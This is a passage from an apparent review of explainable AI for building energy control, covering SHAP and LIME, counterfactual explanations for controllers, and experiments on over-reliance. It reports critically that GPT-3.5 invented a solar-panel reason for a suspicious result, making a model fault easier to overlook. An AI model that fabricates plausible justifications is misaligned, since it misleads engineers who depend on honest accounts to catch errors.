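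Their own example from the first of those days has a more serious problem. SHAP attributed a large reduction in predicted cooling to strong afternoon sunshine. Sun through the windows should increase the need for cooling, so an engineer would suspect a fault in the model. GPT-3.5 wrote that the result was counterintuitive but that solar power might be offsetting the energy needed. Solar panels do not change how much cooling a room needs, and the building description mentions none. The invented reason makes the fault easier to overlook.

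Zhang and Chen also asked what would happen if an operator kept the thermostat at 26 °C instead of cooling the room in advance. GPT-3.5 gave only a general warning that the power might exceed the limit and lead to penalties. The controller had already calculated the result for every combination of settings, including this one, so the answer could have included a figure. A newer language model would probably write a better answer, but it would still need access to that calculation.

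*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) bases its explanations on forecasts of what would happen if a predictive controller did not act. Such controllers often act on predicted conditions, which a list of current readings cannot show. In one of the paper's examples, a greenhouse controller turns on the heating at 5:30 am. LIME attributes this to low temperatures inside and out. The paper's method forecasts that without heating, the greenhouse would fall to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below its 18 °C minimum. An operator can use that forecast to judge whether to override the controller.

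Naagarajan and colleagues did not test whether their method's explanations improve operators' decisions, which they leave to future work. They scored explanations by their similarity to human-written reference answers. For building control, their method scored 0.394 out of 1, compared with 0.225 for LIME and 0.206 for SHAP. They report that a few days of calibration raises the score to about 0.88, but also that calibrating for the building changes it by no more than 1 per cent, and they do not reconcile the two. Seven raters, four of them control engineers, gave the method's explanations an average of 3.29 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.08 for usefulness, though they agreed little about accuracy.

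Researchers can also check explanations directly for mistakes about cause and effect. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) rates language models partly on whether their explanations get the effects of equipment backwards, such as a fan raising the temperature.

### Experiments that measured decisions

Outside building energy, researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations improve decisions, using tasks with right and wrong answers. A fair test compares people who see a prediction with people who see the same prediction and an explanation. If the comparison group sees neither, improvements due to the prediction will look like effects of the explanation.

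*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined the results of experiments on classification tasks. People did better with AI support that included explanations, but the explanations were not the main reason, and the type of explanation made little difference. Among individual studies, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found a benefit, while others found little effect or even harm.

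Overall accuracy can also hide a harmful effect. Suppose an engineer reviews 100 predicted savings, of which 80 are sound and 20 badly wrong.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with a persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound predictions accepted | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 82 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

With the explanation, the engineer trusts the model more and is right just as often, but approves six more bad projects. This would probably look like a success in a satisfaction survey. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how well people recover from a system's errors, as well as their confidence and trust.

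Some experiments have found this kind of over-reliance. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading experiment in which people followed a confident but wrong AI more often when its explanations gave similar past examples than when they gave rules or the contribution of each input. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30 per cent of people who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people given neutral explanations and lower among those given explanations written to persuade.

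Explanations can help when they give people information they could not easily work out themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier studies on this basis. Explanations improved decisions when people were detecting deception, but did little when people were judging the sentiment of a text, because they added hardly any useful information to what people could already see. By the same reasoning, an engineer gains nothing from learning that outdoor temperature is the main influence on heating. The chiller result for ComStock, by contrast, gave a specific reason to doubt the model.

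Language models are a poor substitute for people in these tests. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), participants had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. They were right 50 per cent of the time without help and 51 to 55 per cent with five ordinary kinds of explanation. Explanations tuned on records of human decisions raised this to 64 per cent. When a language model replaced the participants, it scored 76 per cent with explanations that had not been tuned, so a developer who tested only on language models would have greatly overestimated how much those explanations helped people.

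None of these tasks involved buildings, and a trained engineer may be harder to mislead than a typical participant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng, 2026) reviews studies in which experts adjusted their trust to a system's performance while novices continued to over-rely on it. In the paper's own experiment, 85 people played a homeowner and used GPT-4o to find five ways to cut a household's energy bill. Most wrote short questions and left the analysis largely to the model.

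Jung and colleagues compared groups with different levels of self-rated knowledge on 20 measures and found a significant difference on only one, the share of appliances identified. Chance would produce about one such result in 20. Jung and colleagues suggest that the language model evened out differences in expertise. Knowledgeable participants may also not have used what they knew, or people may have rated their own knowledge badly.

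### What different people need to know

An explanation that helps one person may be useless to another, because they have different decisions to make.

| Person | Decision | Useful information | Test of an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whether to insulate the walls | The likely saving in this house, and how wrong it could be | Does the owner choose the measure that saves most for the money? |
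| Design engineer | Which of two designs to recommend | How the options differ, and whether the model has seen similar buildings | Does the engineer reject predictions that contradict a trusted calculation? |
| Plant operator | Whether to override the controller | What the controller expects, and what would happen otherwise | Does the operator override bad actions and leave good ones alone? |
| Programme official | Whether to pay for a claimed saving | How the analyst set the baseline and handled other changes | Does the official find errors planted in a claim? |

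A SHAP chart does not directly give any of the information in the third column. For example, an operator has minutes to decide, so a sentence like "without cooling now, the room will reach 28 °C at 3 pm" is more useful than a ranking of inputs.

How explanations are presented also matters, especially for people without technical training. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) recommends simple dashboards and plain-language summaries for occupants, and more technical explanations for facility managers. *Explainable AI for tailored electricity consumption feedback* (Wastensteiner, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 152 people. Participants could read charts explaining patterns in electricity use, but the paper concludes that the charts should follow familiar designs.

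Giving reasons can also make people more willing to act on advice. *The emergence of Explainability of Intelligent Systems* (2020) reports that users accepted 19 per cent more energy-saving tips when the tips came with financial and environmental arguments. These arguments described the benefits of the advice rather than how a model had arrived at it, and they would also make bad advice more persuasive.

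### Whether opacity keeps models out of buildings

Many researchers say that people reject black-box models because they cannot understand them. Leuthe and colleagues write that the lack of explainability prevents widespread use, and Zhang and Chen say that a lack of trust leads operators to choose rule-based controls. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* calls explainability a prerequisite for adoption and warns that "an operator who does not trust a system will disable it".

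These statements are plausible, but they are assumptions behind the research, not findings. Leuthe's team measured how people felt about explanations, and Krjutškov's team measured how much three specialists liked two tools. Neither team tested whether people would refuse an accurate model that came without an explanation. Zhang and Chen's study included no operators.

There is also some evidence against the claim. Utilities already accept proprietary baselines, and designers use commercial simulation programs whose code they cannot see. Neubauer and colleagues describe trials in a real office in which a language model, a highly opaque kind of model, chose the heating and cooling settings. The trials lasted about seven and a half weeks, and they report energy savings of 47.9 per cent. The model's opacity did not prevent the trials, although people remained involved throughout and such a short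 test does not show that a landlord would buy the system.

Cost may be a bigger obstacle. Neubauer and colleagues write that connecting advanced controls to an old, poorly documented building often takes more effort than the projected savings justify. Suppose a controller would save £3,000 a year, and an engineer charges £20,000 to identify the sensors and connect the controller. The owner would need almost seven years to recover the money, and an explanation of the controller's decisions would not shorten that time.

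Concerns about data and liability are harder to separate from concerns about opacity. Privacy law may cover occupancy records, which can rule out sending them to an outside company's language model, however good the model's explanations are. An operator who remains legally responsible for comfort and safety may want an explanation as protection if something goes wrong. In that case, a vendor warranty or a reliable way to switch back to the old controls might persuade the operator just as well.

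A trial could separate some of these causes. A vendor could offer the same controller to 200 buildings, include explanations for a randomly chosen half, and pay for installation in half of each group. If free installation raised the number of buyers much more than explanations did, the vendor would know that cost was the greater barrier. Following the buildings for a year would also show whether operators with explanations kept the controller running and overrode it at the right times.
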